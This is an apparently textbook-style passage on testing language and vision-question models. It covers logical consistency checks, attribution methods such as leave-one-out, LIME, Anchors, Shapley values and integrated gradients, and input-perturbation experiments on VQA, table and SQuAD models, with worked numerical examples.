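Although this kind of correction makes the system more useful, it makes the consistency check less informative. ConCoRD doesn't alter the original model, so any shortcuts the model uses remain, but fewer contradictions reveal them. The inference models also learned from datasets such as MultiNLI, which contain the annotation cues that hypothesis-only classifiers exploit. To find out what a model relies on, it is better to run the check before applying the correction.

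*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) applies a similar idea to current language models. Its method queries a model about whether a hypothesis is true, false or unknown, does the same for the hypothesis's negation, and reconciles the answers. This improved both models tested, mostly by replacing an unnecessary "unknown" with a definite answer. According to the paper, however, a system can satisfy a logical relation and still be wrong.

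### Current language models

Contradictions persist in much more capable models. In April 2026, Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 350 families of short logic questions. Each family has a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", adds that it is raining and asks whether the ground is wet. Its reformulations are:

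- Contrapositive: the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The answer stays "yes".
- Double negation: "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" The answer stays "yes".
- Negation: "Is the ground not wet?" The answer becomes "no".
- Passive voice: "Is the ground made wet?" The answer stays "yes".

A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. This rule avoids the weakness of the 2019 averages: negation reverses the answer, so a model that always answers "yes" fails every family whose base answer is "yes" or "no". "High reasoning" in the table means that the model does more intermediate reasoning before answering.

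| Model | Base accuracy | Consistent families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
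| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

Gu and Chen use passive questions as a control for rewording and conclude that logical changes cause the failures. The comparison supports this for GPT-5.4-mini, but the control is fairly weak because "Is the ground made wet?" is shorter and more ordinary than a double negation with capital letters. A control sentence as long and strange as the double negation, but without the extra logic, would isolate the cause better.

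The family score also mixes accuracy with consistency. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". A model that gave this answer to all five versions of a question would be consistent, but the score would count the family as inconsistent. GPT-5.4's overall score is 86.6% both normally and with high reasoning, but without the questions about "all" and "some", it rises from 85.7% to 97.7% with high reasoning.

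The negated question "Is it not correct that the conclusion follows?" literally asks whether the conclusion fails to follow, but English speakers use such questions to invite agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that this wording can encourage a language model to agree with the questioner. This tendency resembles the older "yes" habit in VQA and could be mistaken for a failure of logic. The study therefore also uses more neutral pairs of questions that begin "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

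Open questions need another way of comparing answers, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the tested model's answers to a question and its negation mean the same thing. These judgments matched human judgments in 96% of cases. Equivalent answers suggest that the tested model failed to account for the negation, which is a form of over-stability.

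### Checks when nobody knows the answer

Measuring answer consistency requires known answers because it starts from questions that the model got right, but many logical relations can be checked without them. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests language models on pairs such as "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" and "A Golden Retriever is a reptile", of which a model should accept exactly one. Accepting both is an error regardless of which statement is true, but a model that accepted only the second would satisfy the constraint despite being wrong.

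These checks are most useful for predictions about the future. Nobody can score a forecast for 2030 yet, but a forecaster that gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening has already made a mistake. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such mistakes by arbitrage, meaning the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

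Suppose a forecaster's score on each question is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It gives probability p₁ to an event and p₂ to the event's negation. A competitor gives q and 1 − q. Over the two questions, the competitor's advantage is

- 2 log q − log p₁ − log(1 − p₂) if the event happens
- 2 log(1 − q) − log(1 − p₁) − log p₂ if it doesn't

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.6, the competitor can choose q = 0.5 and gain about 0.04 in either case. If p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, no choice of q guarantees a gain. The size of the guaranteed gain therefore measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, and it can be calculated years before the outcome is known.

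The study also describes a forecaster that corrects itself by adopting the competitor's probabilities. In the example, 60% and 60% become 50% and 50%. The new forecasts are consistent, but if the event is very likely, the forecast for it is now less accurate. A forecaster that gives 50% to everything would pass the negation check every time. A tester could catch it by asking about three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, because its probabilities would add up to 150%.

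## Explaining one prediction by removing or replacing words

Attributions score each word's influence on one prediction. They can help find which input words led to a mistake, which a contradiction between two answers doesn't show. Most attribution methods perturb the input by removing or replacing words, then record how the model's probability changes. A tester can use the scores to decide which feature to edit next.

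### Leave-one-out importance

The simplest method deletes one word at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, give the definition

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where y is the label that the model predicts for the full text x, and f is the probability it gives to that label. A positive score means that the prediction loses probability without the word. A text of n words takes n extra runs of the model.

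Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The soup was not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive. All probabilities in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup was not bad | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| soup | The was not bad | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| was | The soup not bad | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| not | The soup was bad | 0.05 | 0.75 |
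| bad | The soup was not | 0.35 | 0.45 |

"Not" has the highest score, as it should, but "bad" also has a high positive score. The classifier doesn't treat "bad" as praise, since "The soup was bad" gets a probability of only 0.05. Someone who saw only the scores might think that it does.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores a word by erasing it from a film-review sentence and measuring the relative change in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Because the score uses the correct label instead of the predicted one, a negative score marks a word that misleads the model. For one recurrent network, "revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing it removed 90% of the loss, which is enough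 to raise the correct label's probability from 10% to 79%, for example. "Bonehead" had a similar score in the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In both cases the network relied too much on the word's usual sentiment and too little on its context.

### When words interact

Suppose that the classifier gives "The soup was", without either "not" or "bad", a probability of 0.50. The two words together then add 0.30 to the probability, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 1.20. The scores don't add up because the effect of each word depends on the other. Adding "not" to "The soup was" lowers the probability by 0.15, while adding it to "The soup was bad" raises it by 0.75. The size of the interaction is

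f(both words) − f(only "not") − f(only "bad") + f(neither) = 0.80 − 0.35 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.90

If each word had the same effect with or without the other, the result would be 0.

Deleting one word at a time can also understate a word's influence when another word has a similar effect. Suppose "The soup was excellent, truly wonderful" scores 0.98, deleting either "excellent" or "wonderful" lowers the score to 0.97, and deleting both lowers it to 0.55. Each word then has an importance of 0.01, although together they account for 0.43. UNMASK had this problem with long film reviews. Spurious features can be missed in the same way. If a review names its director twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, even if the classifier relies heavily on the name.

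Li and colleagues therefore also look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. They train a second program to choose the set by trial and error. Such a set can include both "excellent" and "wonderful", but this method doesn't score each word separately.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes many combinations of words and summarises the results with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps for a text classifier:

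1. List the distinct words in the text x. Any shortened copy z then corresponds to a row of ones and zeros, z′, with a 1 for each word that the copy keeps.
2. Make thousands of copies. For each one, draw at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The setting σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
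5. Pick at most K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model g to the weighted copies using those words.

The coefficients of g are the scores. In general, LIME looks for the explanation

g = argmin [L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)]

where L measures how badly g imitates the classifier near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, L is the weighted squared error

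L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

and Ω rules out any g that uses more than K words. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

The weights can matter a great deal. In the soup example, suppose that LIME may delete only "not" and "bad". There are four possible copies, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.50. The best linear fit depends on how much the more distant copies count:

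| Weight with no word / one word / both words deleted | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The last row reproduces the leave-one-out scores. All three rows describe the same classifier and sentence, and none contains a calculation error. But a linear model can't represent the interaction, so with equal weights, g misses each of the four probabilities by 0.225. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, and they suggest reporting how well g fits the copies. The random choice of copies can also affect the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

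### A classifier that depended on message headers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. But when they applied LIME to one message, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

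To estimate how well the classifier would do outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the words unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier had the better test score but did worse on the web pages, where it was only a little better than guessing. Its score fell by 36.7 points between the two. The removed words explain only part of that drop, since the cleaned classifier also lost 19.6 points, perhaps because people write differently on web pages than in newsgroups.

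Counting words would have shown that "Posting" goes with atheism in the data. LIME added evidence that this classifier's output depends on the word. A person still had to recognise the word as irrelevant, but even people with no training in machine learning could do this. Crowdworkers looked at ten explanations at a time and marked words for removal, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without them. Three rounds took a worker just under 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words on average, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. Header words are easy to recognise as irrelevant, however. A crowdworker who saw a high score for "not" in an inference model would have no simple way to tell whether the model was using the word properly.

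### Anchors

A LIME score applies to one text, and users may wrongly carry it over to another. In "This movie is not bad", "not" gets a positive sentiment score, so someone might expect it to make "not good" more positive as well. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the scores with a rule that specifies when it applies. For the movie sentence, the rule is that the model will almost always predict "positive" if "not" and "bad" are both present.

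Let A be a set of words from the text x. It is an anchor if

P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ

where f now stands for the predicted label, and z is a random perturbation of x that keeps every word in A. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95. The probability on the left is the anchor's precision. Its coverage is the share of all perturbed texts that contain the words in A. The whole text always has a precision of 1 but is useless as an explanation, so among the sets that reach the threshold, the method prefers those with high coverage.

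Checking every set of words would take too long, so the search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the word that seems to raise precision the most. It uses most of its model runs to compare the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

A very short anchor can reveal over-stability. A VQA model answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor for this answer was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and to a nonsensical question about a toenail. The anchor shows users that the answer doesn't depend on the noun, at least for this picture.

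An anchor's precision depends on how the program perturbs the other words. The 2018 paper describes replacing them with similar words of the same part of speech, so that sentences stay coherent. But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that, by default, the published code gives each word outside the anchor a one-half probability of being replaced with "UNK", a placeholder for an unknown word. Users can have BERT suggest the replacements instead.

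Lopardo and colleagues study an idealised version of the method that examines every possible anchor. They prove that the anchor will not contain a word the classifier ignores, but can omit a word the classifier needs if the text repeats it often enough. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" only when a review contains both "cheap" and "good", and one review contains "cheap" once and "good" five times. If the program keeps "cheap" fixed, at least one "good" remains in 31 of 32 copies on average, so the precision is 97% and "cheap" alone qualifies as an anchor.

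### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Applied to a prediction, they average a word's effect over all the contexts in which it could be added. If F is the set of all M words and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

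where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In the soup example, "not" changes the probability by −0.15 without "bad" and by +0.75 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. "Bad" changes the probability by −0.45 without "not" and by +0.45 with it, which averages to 0.

These two scores add up to 0.30, exactly what the two words contribute together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input gets no score, and that a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. They show that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights does not, but its regression returns Shapley values if a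 copy that keeps k of the M words gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both.

Scores with these properties can still be hard to interpret. The Shapley value of "bad" is zero because two large effects cancel out, and a tester who used the scores to choose words to edit would skip it. Exact values also take a lot of computation, since a 20-word sentence has over a million subsets, so Lundberg and Lee estimate them from a sample of subsets. They define f(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, but in practice they usually have to assume that the features are independent, which is false of the words in a sentence.

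Integrated gradients need access to the inside of the network but far fewer runs. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The gradient at the input itself can be misleading, because a prediction that has already reached its maximum no longer responds to small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead add up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

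IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For text, the baseline can be a sequence of zeros, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even for a simple function. One example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, which rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to it. The Shapley method changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. In each order, the first change has no effect and the second produces the full increase, so each number gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

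### The objection that deletion produces broken text

Deleting "not" from "The soup was not bad" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "bad" leaves "The soup was not", which is unlike anything in a typical set of reviews. The probability of 0.35 might reflect what the classifier learned about "not", or just the fact that the sentence is broken. LIME removes several words from most of its copies, so it learns largely from broken text like this. Integrated gradients have a similar problem, because most points on the line between the baseline and the input don't correspond to any real words.

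Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) develop this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Earlier critics had argued that nobody can tell whether a model does worse on the shortened text because it lacks information or because the text is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model, the cause is clear, since removing the words changed the prediction. The problem, in their view, is that people expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On an input unlike that data, the output also depends on unrelated factors, such as the model's random initial weights.

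They give an extreme example in which someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with [MASK], the symbol BERT uses for hidden words. Every score then compares the prediction for the original word with the output for [MASK] alone. Since [MASK] never appeared in the sentiment data, every score depends on an output that the data did not determine.

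Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words:

- deleting them and closing the gap
- replacing them with the symbol for hidden words
- replacing their internal representations with zeros
- preventing the rest of the network from attending to them
- filling the gap with words proposed by a language model and combining the predictions

One experiment compared methods of removing words from inputs to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models trained on SNLI or on SST-2 film reviews. Every method removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words), so any difference in accuracy comes from the method. Replacing tokens with the symbol for hidden words and blocking attention to them preserved accuracy best. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when tokens were replaced with zeros than with the symbol. The importance assigned to a word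 can therefore depend on how it is removed, which most users never see.

**Plausible replacement words.** One reply to the objection is to compare the original text with natural alternatives. In place of the broken sentence, the tester uses an average over likely replacement words w:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − Σ p(w | rest of the text) × f(y | x with w in place of word i)

For "The soup was not ___", a language model might propose "good" with a probability of 0.5, "hot" with 0.3 and "bad" with 0.2. If the classifier gives the resulting sentences probabilities of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.80, the weighted average is 0.28 and the importance of "bad" is 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52.

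This method often lagged the best one by more than 10 points in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. A fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by introducing misleading evidence, such as "good" in the soup sentence, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the filled-in texts were more unusual inputs for the classifier. A more serious drawback for finding spurious features is that a language model may restore the word being tested. If a review mentions "Steven Spielberg" and the tester hides only the surname, the most likely replacement is "Spielberg". The average then hardly differs from the original prediction, so the surname gets a score near zero even if the classifier depends on it.

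Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones, so that texts with missing words resemble its training data. For each training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On texts with missing words, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

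The scores then depend more on what the model learned from data, but they describe a different model, so someone auditing a finished classifier can't use this remedy. It may also encourage the shortcuts that a tester is trying to find. Training a model to label an SNLI pair from 5% of its words rewards it for predicting contradiction from the word "nobody".

**Realistic edits.** People or language models can instead rewrite the text so that it remains natural, as in contrast sets and UNMASK. This avoids broken sentences but takes more work, and a rewrite often changes several words at once. Rewriting is therefore a good way to test one suspicion about the model, but it is poorly suited to scoring every word in a text. Deleting words takes less work and can be used first to find a suspicion to test.

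### From a score to a test

In an example from Feng and colleagues, the lowest importance score is the most revealing. According to a passage about the Super Bowl, the Panthers used San Jose State's practice facility before the game and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Asked where the Broncos practised, a reading-comprehension model correctly answers "Stanford University", yet "Broncos" has the lowest importance score of any word in the question. Without that word, nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model gives the same answer and is still about 90% confident. Feng and colleagues regard this as a fault in the model, which the low score correctly exposes. (They then continue deleting the least important words, a procedure they call input reduction.) The low score is also a reason to test the model with realistic text, by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers"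 and checking whether the answer changes to San Jose State.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used this approach to search systematically for weaknesses. They applied integrated gradients to their 2017 VQA network, using the same image with an empty question as the baseline. Across the validation questions, the highest scores usually went to words such as "what", "how", "there" and "doing", while nouns often scored close to zero. If the scores are right, changing the nouns should have little effect on the network's answers, but adding unnecessary words like the high-scoring ones should make the answers worse.

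To test the first prediction, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". The network kept its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Most of the altered questions make no sense, and the network could not decline to answer, so repeating an answer is sometimes reasonable. But a network that used the subject to find the right part of the picture should have changed its answer more often. They did not compare these results with replacements by high-scoring nouns, which would have shown whether the scores can distinguish nouns that matter from nouns that don't.

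For the second prediction, they did include a control. They added irrelevant phrases to the start of every question. Only some of these phrases contained high-scoring words.

| Added phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| **With high-scoring words** | |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% |
| in not many words | 32.5% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% |
| All three combined | 19.0% |
| **Control phrases** | |
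| answer this for me | 49.8% |
| tell me | 51.3% |
| answer this | 55.7% |
| All three combined | 46.9% |

The combined figures count a question as correct only if the network answers it correctly with every phrase in the group. The 19% is therefore a worst case over three attempts, and no single phrase lowers accuracy that much. The difference between the groups is large whether the phrases are combined or taken singly. The control phrases are shorter on average, but length alone can't explain the difference, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and accuracy is 17.3 points lower with the first. These phrases don't change the correct answer, so every new error is due to over-sensitivity, even though the same network was over-stable when the subject changed.

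Mudrakarta and colleagues also deleted every word except those that most often had the highest score. When they kept only the word "color", the network retained more than half of its original accuracy, but it retains 44.3% even when every question is empty. In absolute terms, accuracy is about 27% with empty questions and at least a little over 30% with "color". Most questions don't contain "color", so for them this test is the same as deleting the whole question.

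Mudrakarta and colleagues take the result for empty questions as a sign that the network relies largely on the image. Goyal and colleagues found that always answering "yes" gives 27.4% accuracy on VQA, so a simpler explanation may be that the network falls back on its most common answer. Replacing the images as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether the same phrases work on other models

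An attribution describes one model, so a phrase that exploits it may not affect another model in the same way. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried similar phrases on VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Many of the questions can't be answered, often because the photograph is unsuitable. Halbe computed the attributions on a model trained on ordinary VQA data, then tested the phrases on two models trained on VizWiz.

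For Pythia, the winner of the 2018 VizWiz challenge, "in not many words" lowered accuracy from 53% to 42.3%, and "answer this for me" lowered it to 46.3%. The gap between the two phrases is 4 points for Pythia and only 1.4 for the second model, compared with 17.3 for the network that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested. "Answer this for me" is a less suitable control for these models because "this" had a high score in Halbe's attributions. Even so, much of the drop in accuracy on VizWiz seems to come from adding any phrase at all.

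Pythia's errors also took a different form, because it called more questions unanswerable. Combining "in not many words" with "what is the answer to" raised the share of such replies from 58% to 97% and lowered accuracy to 38.2%. Pythia also usually replied "unanswerable" when Halbe replaced words so that the meaning changed. Halbe counts this as robustness, and it is certainly better than repeating the old answer. But Pythia also rejects valid questions when a polite phrase is added, so it may not be detecting that the changed questions make no sense.

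### Tables

Mudrakarta and colleagues also examined Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about Wikipedia tables. It selects a sequence of operations, such as picking the first row or taking a maximum, and the columns they apply to. A program then runs these operations on the table to produce the answer. The network's accuracy was 33.5%, which was good for its type at the time.

For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the network chose one operation that discards the last row and another that picks the first of the remaining rows. The word "gold" had the highest attribution for picking the first row. The answer was correct, but only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. Reordering the rows tests for this reliance on order without changing the correct answer. On a version of the dataset with altered tables, accuracy fell to 23%.

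Other attributions pointed to function words. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation that moves to the next row, and deleting the word made the answer wrong. Removing such words from all questions lowered accuracy to 28.5%. Search engine users often omit these words, so relying on them is also a practical weakness.

Added phrases had a much larger effect. Four phrases built from words that trigger irrelevant operations, tried at both the start and the end of each question, lowered accuracy to 3.3% in the worst case. Two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", lowered it to 27.1%. The larger number of trigger phrases, which gave the network more chances to fail, explains very little of this gap, since two of the four alone lowered accuracy to 5.6%.

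Some of the network's choices did not depend on the question. When Mudrakarta and colleagues left the question empty, about 37% of the operations were the same as with the real question. Column names such as "gold", "silver" and "rank" led the network to discard the last row, presumably because medal tables often end with a row of totals. In a table without a totals row, discarding the last row removes a real country from the comparison.

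### Passages

Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether attributions can predict which of Jia and Liang's added sentences will make a reading comprehension model answer incorrectly. They studied a leading SQuAD network from 2018. When asked who was Count of Melfi, the network still answered correctly after "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco." was added to the passage. It answered incorrectly when "Bracco" was changed to "Melfi", a question word with a high attribution score.

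They then analysed 1,000 added sentences for questions that the network had originally answered correctly, and found that 508 of them fooled it. Sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question fooled the network 37% of the time, and the rest fooled it 60% of the time.

The attributions therefore help somewhat in predicting what will mislead the network, but this evidence is weaker than the prefix experiment. A sentence that keeps the important nouns of a question usually shares more words with it, and Jia and Liang had already found that shared words mislead these models. The 1,000 sentences also came from an existing collection, so the two groups may differ in other ways. In several of the examples they improved by hand, Mudrakarta and colleagues both restored a high-scoring noun and moved the sentence to the start of the passage, so either change could explain the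 improvement. A better test would make two versions of each sentence in the same position, one restoring a high-scoring noun from the question and the other a low-scoring noun. If the scores are right, the first version should mislead the network more often.

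## Comparing explanations before and after a perturbation

An attribution for "The soup was not bad" describes a classifier's behaviour on that one sentence. To draw a more general conclusion, such as that the classifier handles negation, a tester needs to know whether "The broth was not bad" would get similar attribution scores. Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input is perturbed. Checking stability requires a measure of how similar two explanations are and a way to tell a change in the model's behaviour from an error in the explainer, the method that produces the scores.

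### Measures of stability

The scores for the original and reworded sentences in this example are invented. Those for the original are the leave-one-out scores from the previous section.

| Word | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.75 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| bad | 0.45 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 |
| soup / broth | 0.02 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| The | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 |
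| was | 0.00 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |

Rank correlation compares the two orderings of the words. Spearman's version uses the difference d between each word's two ranks. Here two of the n = 5 words move by one place, so

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Of the ten pairs of words, nine keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

The other common measure is the overlap of the top k words. For k = 2, the sets are {not, bad} and {not, broth}, which share one word out of two, or 50%. Some studies use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two sets and is 1/3 here.

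These measures can differ on how serious a change is. If "The" and "was" had swapped places instead of "bad" and "broth", ρ and τ would be the same, but the top two words would not have changed. For a user who sees only the highlighted words, overlap is the better measure, though it depends on k. With k = 3, the overlap in the example is 100%.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input. If e(x) is the list of scores for input x, their measure is

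L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance and "near" means within a chosen radius. In the soup example, the scores move by a distance of 0.38. If "soup" and "broth" are 0.5 apart in the network's internal representation, the ratio for this pair is about 0.75. No value of L is ideal in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare explainers. They also define a version that takes x′ from the existing test examples, because a very small change makes no sense for categories, and the same is true of words. Their experiments used tables and images. For one photograph, a change that people could hardly see moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different explanation.

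Some published stability scores compare explanations of different inputs, rather than explanations of the same input before and after a perturbation. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, replaced about 20% of the words in film reviews with synonyms and explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values. Their score is the average similarity between explanations of different reviews with the same label, so its drop from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT on the SST-2 test set does not show that the explanation of any particular review changed. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust, but its score on the same test set fell by 23%, from 0.0061 to 0.0047, compared with 14%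 for BERT.

### When the prediction or the explanation changes

A tester who records both the prediction and the explanation will get one of four results:

| Prediction | Explanation | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The model uses the same words in both texts | The explainer favours those words whatever the model does |
| Same | Different | The model reaches the same answer from different words | Random error in the explainer, or an edit that moved the evidence |
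| Different | Same | The same words matter, but they now favour another answer | A tiny shift in a probability close to the threshold |
| Different | Different | The model has switched to other evidence | An edit that changed the correct answer or produced unusual text |

Testers usually hope that a meaning-preserving edit will leave both the prediction and the explanation unchanged, but a model that relies on a spurious feature can also produce this result. If a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" in the header, for example, that word will probably get a high score both before and after someone rewords the body. The explainer may also be biased in a way that makes explanations look stable. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested classifiers on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, and found that a simple gradient method strongly favoured the start of the text.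 Running the same explainer on a model with random weights helps to rule out such a bias, because the scores should change if they depend on what the model has learned.

A correct edit can preserve the prediction and still require a new explanation. If "The soup was not bad" becomes "The soup was good", the prediction should stay positive, but the explanation has to change because "not" and "bad" are gone. The tester should either leave the high-scoring words unedited or write down in advance how the scores should change. Repeating the explainer on the unedited text shows how much of the change is random error.

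A perturbation can change the prediction without changing the explanation. Changing "not bad" to "not good" should reverse the prediction, and "not" and the adjective should have high scores in both sentences. But if changing "soup" to "broth" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.52 to 0.48, the label flips although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. The tester can tell these cases apart by comparing the probabilities. The tester also has to compare scores for the same label. With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so a word's leave-one-out score for "negative" is minus its score for "positive". A program that always explains the predicted label could therefore report a rank correlation of −1 for an explanation that has not changed.

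If both the prediction and the explanation change after a meaning-preserving edit, the model is over-sensitive, and the words whose scores rose are good candidates for the cause. Both will often change in a model that works properly if the edit changes the correct answer, so the tester has to confirm that the edit kept the meaning and compare the result with that of a control edit.

### Input reduction

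Feng and colleagues found many cases in which the prediction stayed the same while the explanation changed. Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Compute the importance of every word in the question or hypothesis.
2. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
3. Recompute the scores for the shorter text and delete again.
4. Stop when any further deletion would change the prediction.

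Feng and colleagues save time by estimating all the scores from a single gradient calculation, which selected the same words as deleting each word in turn. To find the shortest text that keeps the prediction, they use beam search, which follows up to five candidates at a time instead of only the lowest-scoring word. They leave the passage, premise or image unchanged.

In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. DrQA, a reading-comprehension network from 2017, correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. After input reduction shortened the question to "did", the network gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

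Across the SQuAD validation questions, the average reduced question had 2.27 words. People who saw reduced versions of 200 questions that the network had answered correctly had an F1 of 31.72%, compared with 80.58% for people who saw the full questions. People preferred the reduced questions to questions with randomly deleted words only 53.7% of the time. The procedure itself partly causes the contrast between people and the network, because it deletes only words that the network doesn't need. If it deleted only words that people don't need, people could probably still answer the reduced questions.

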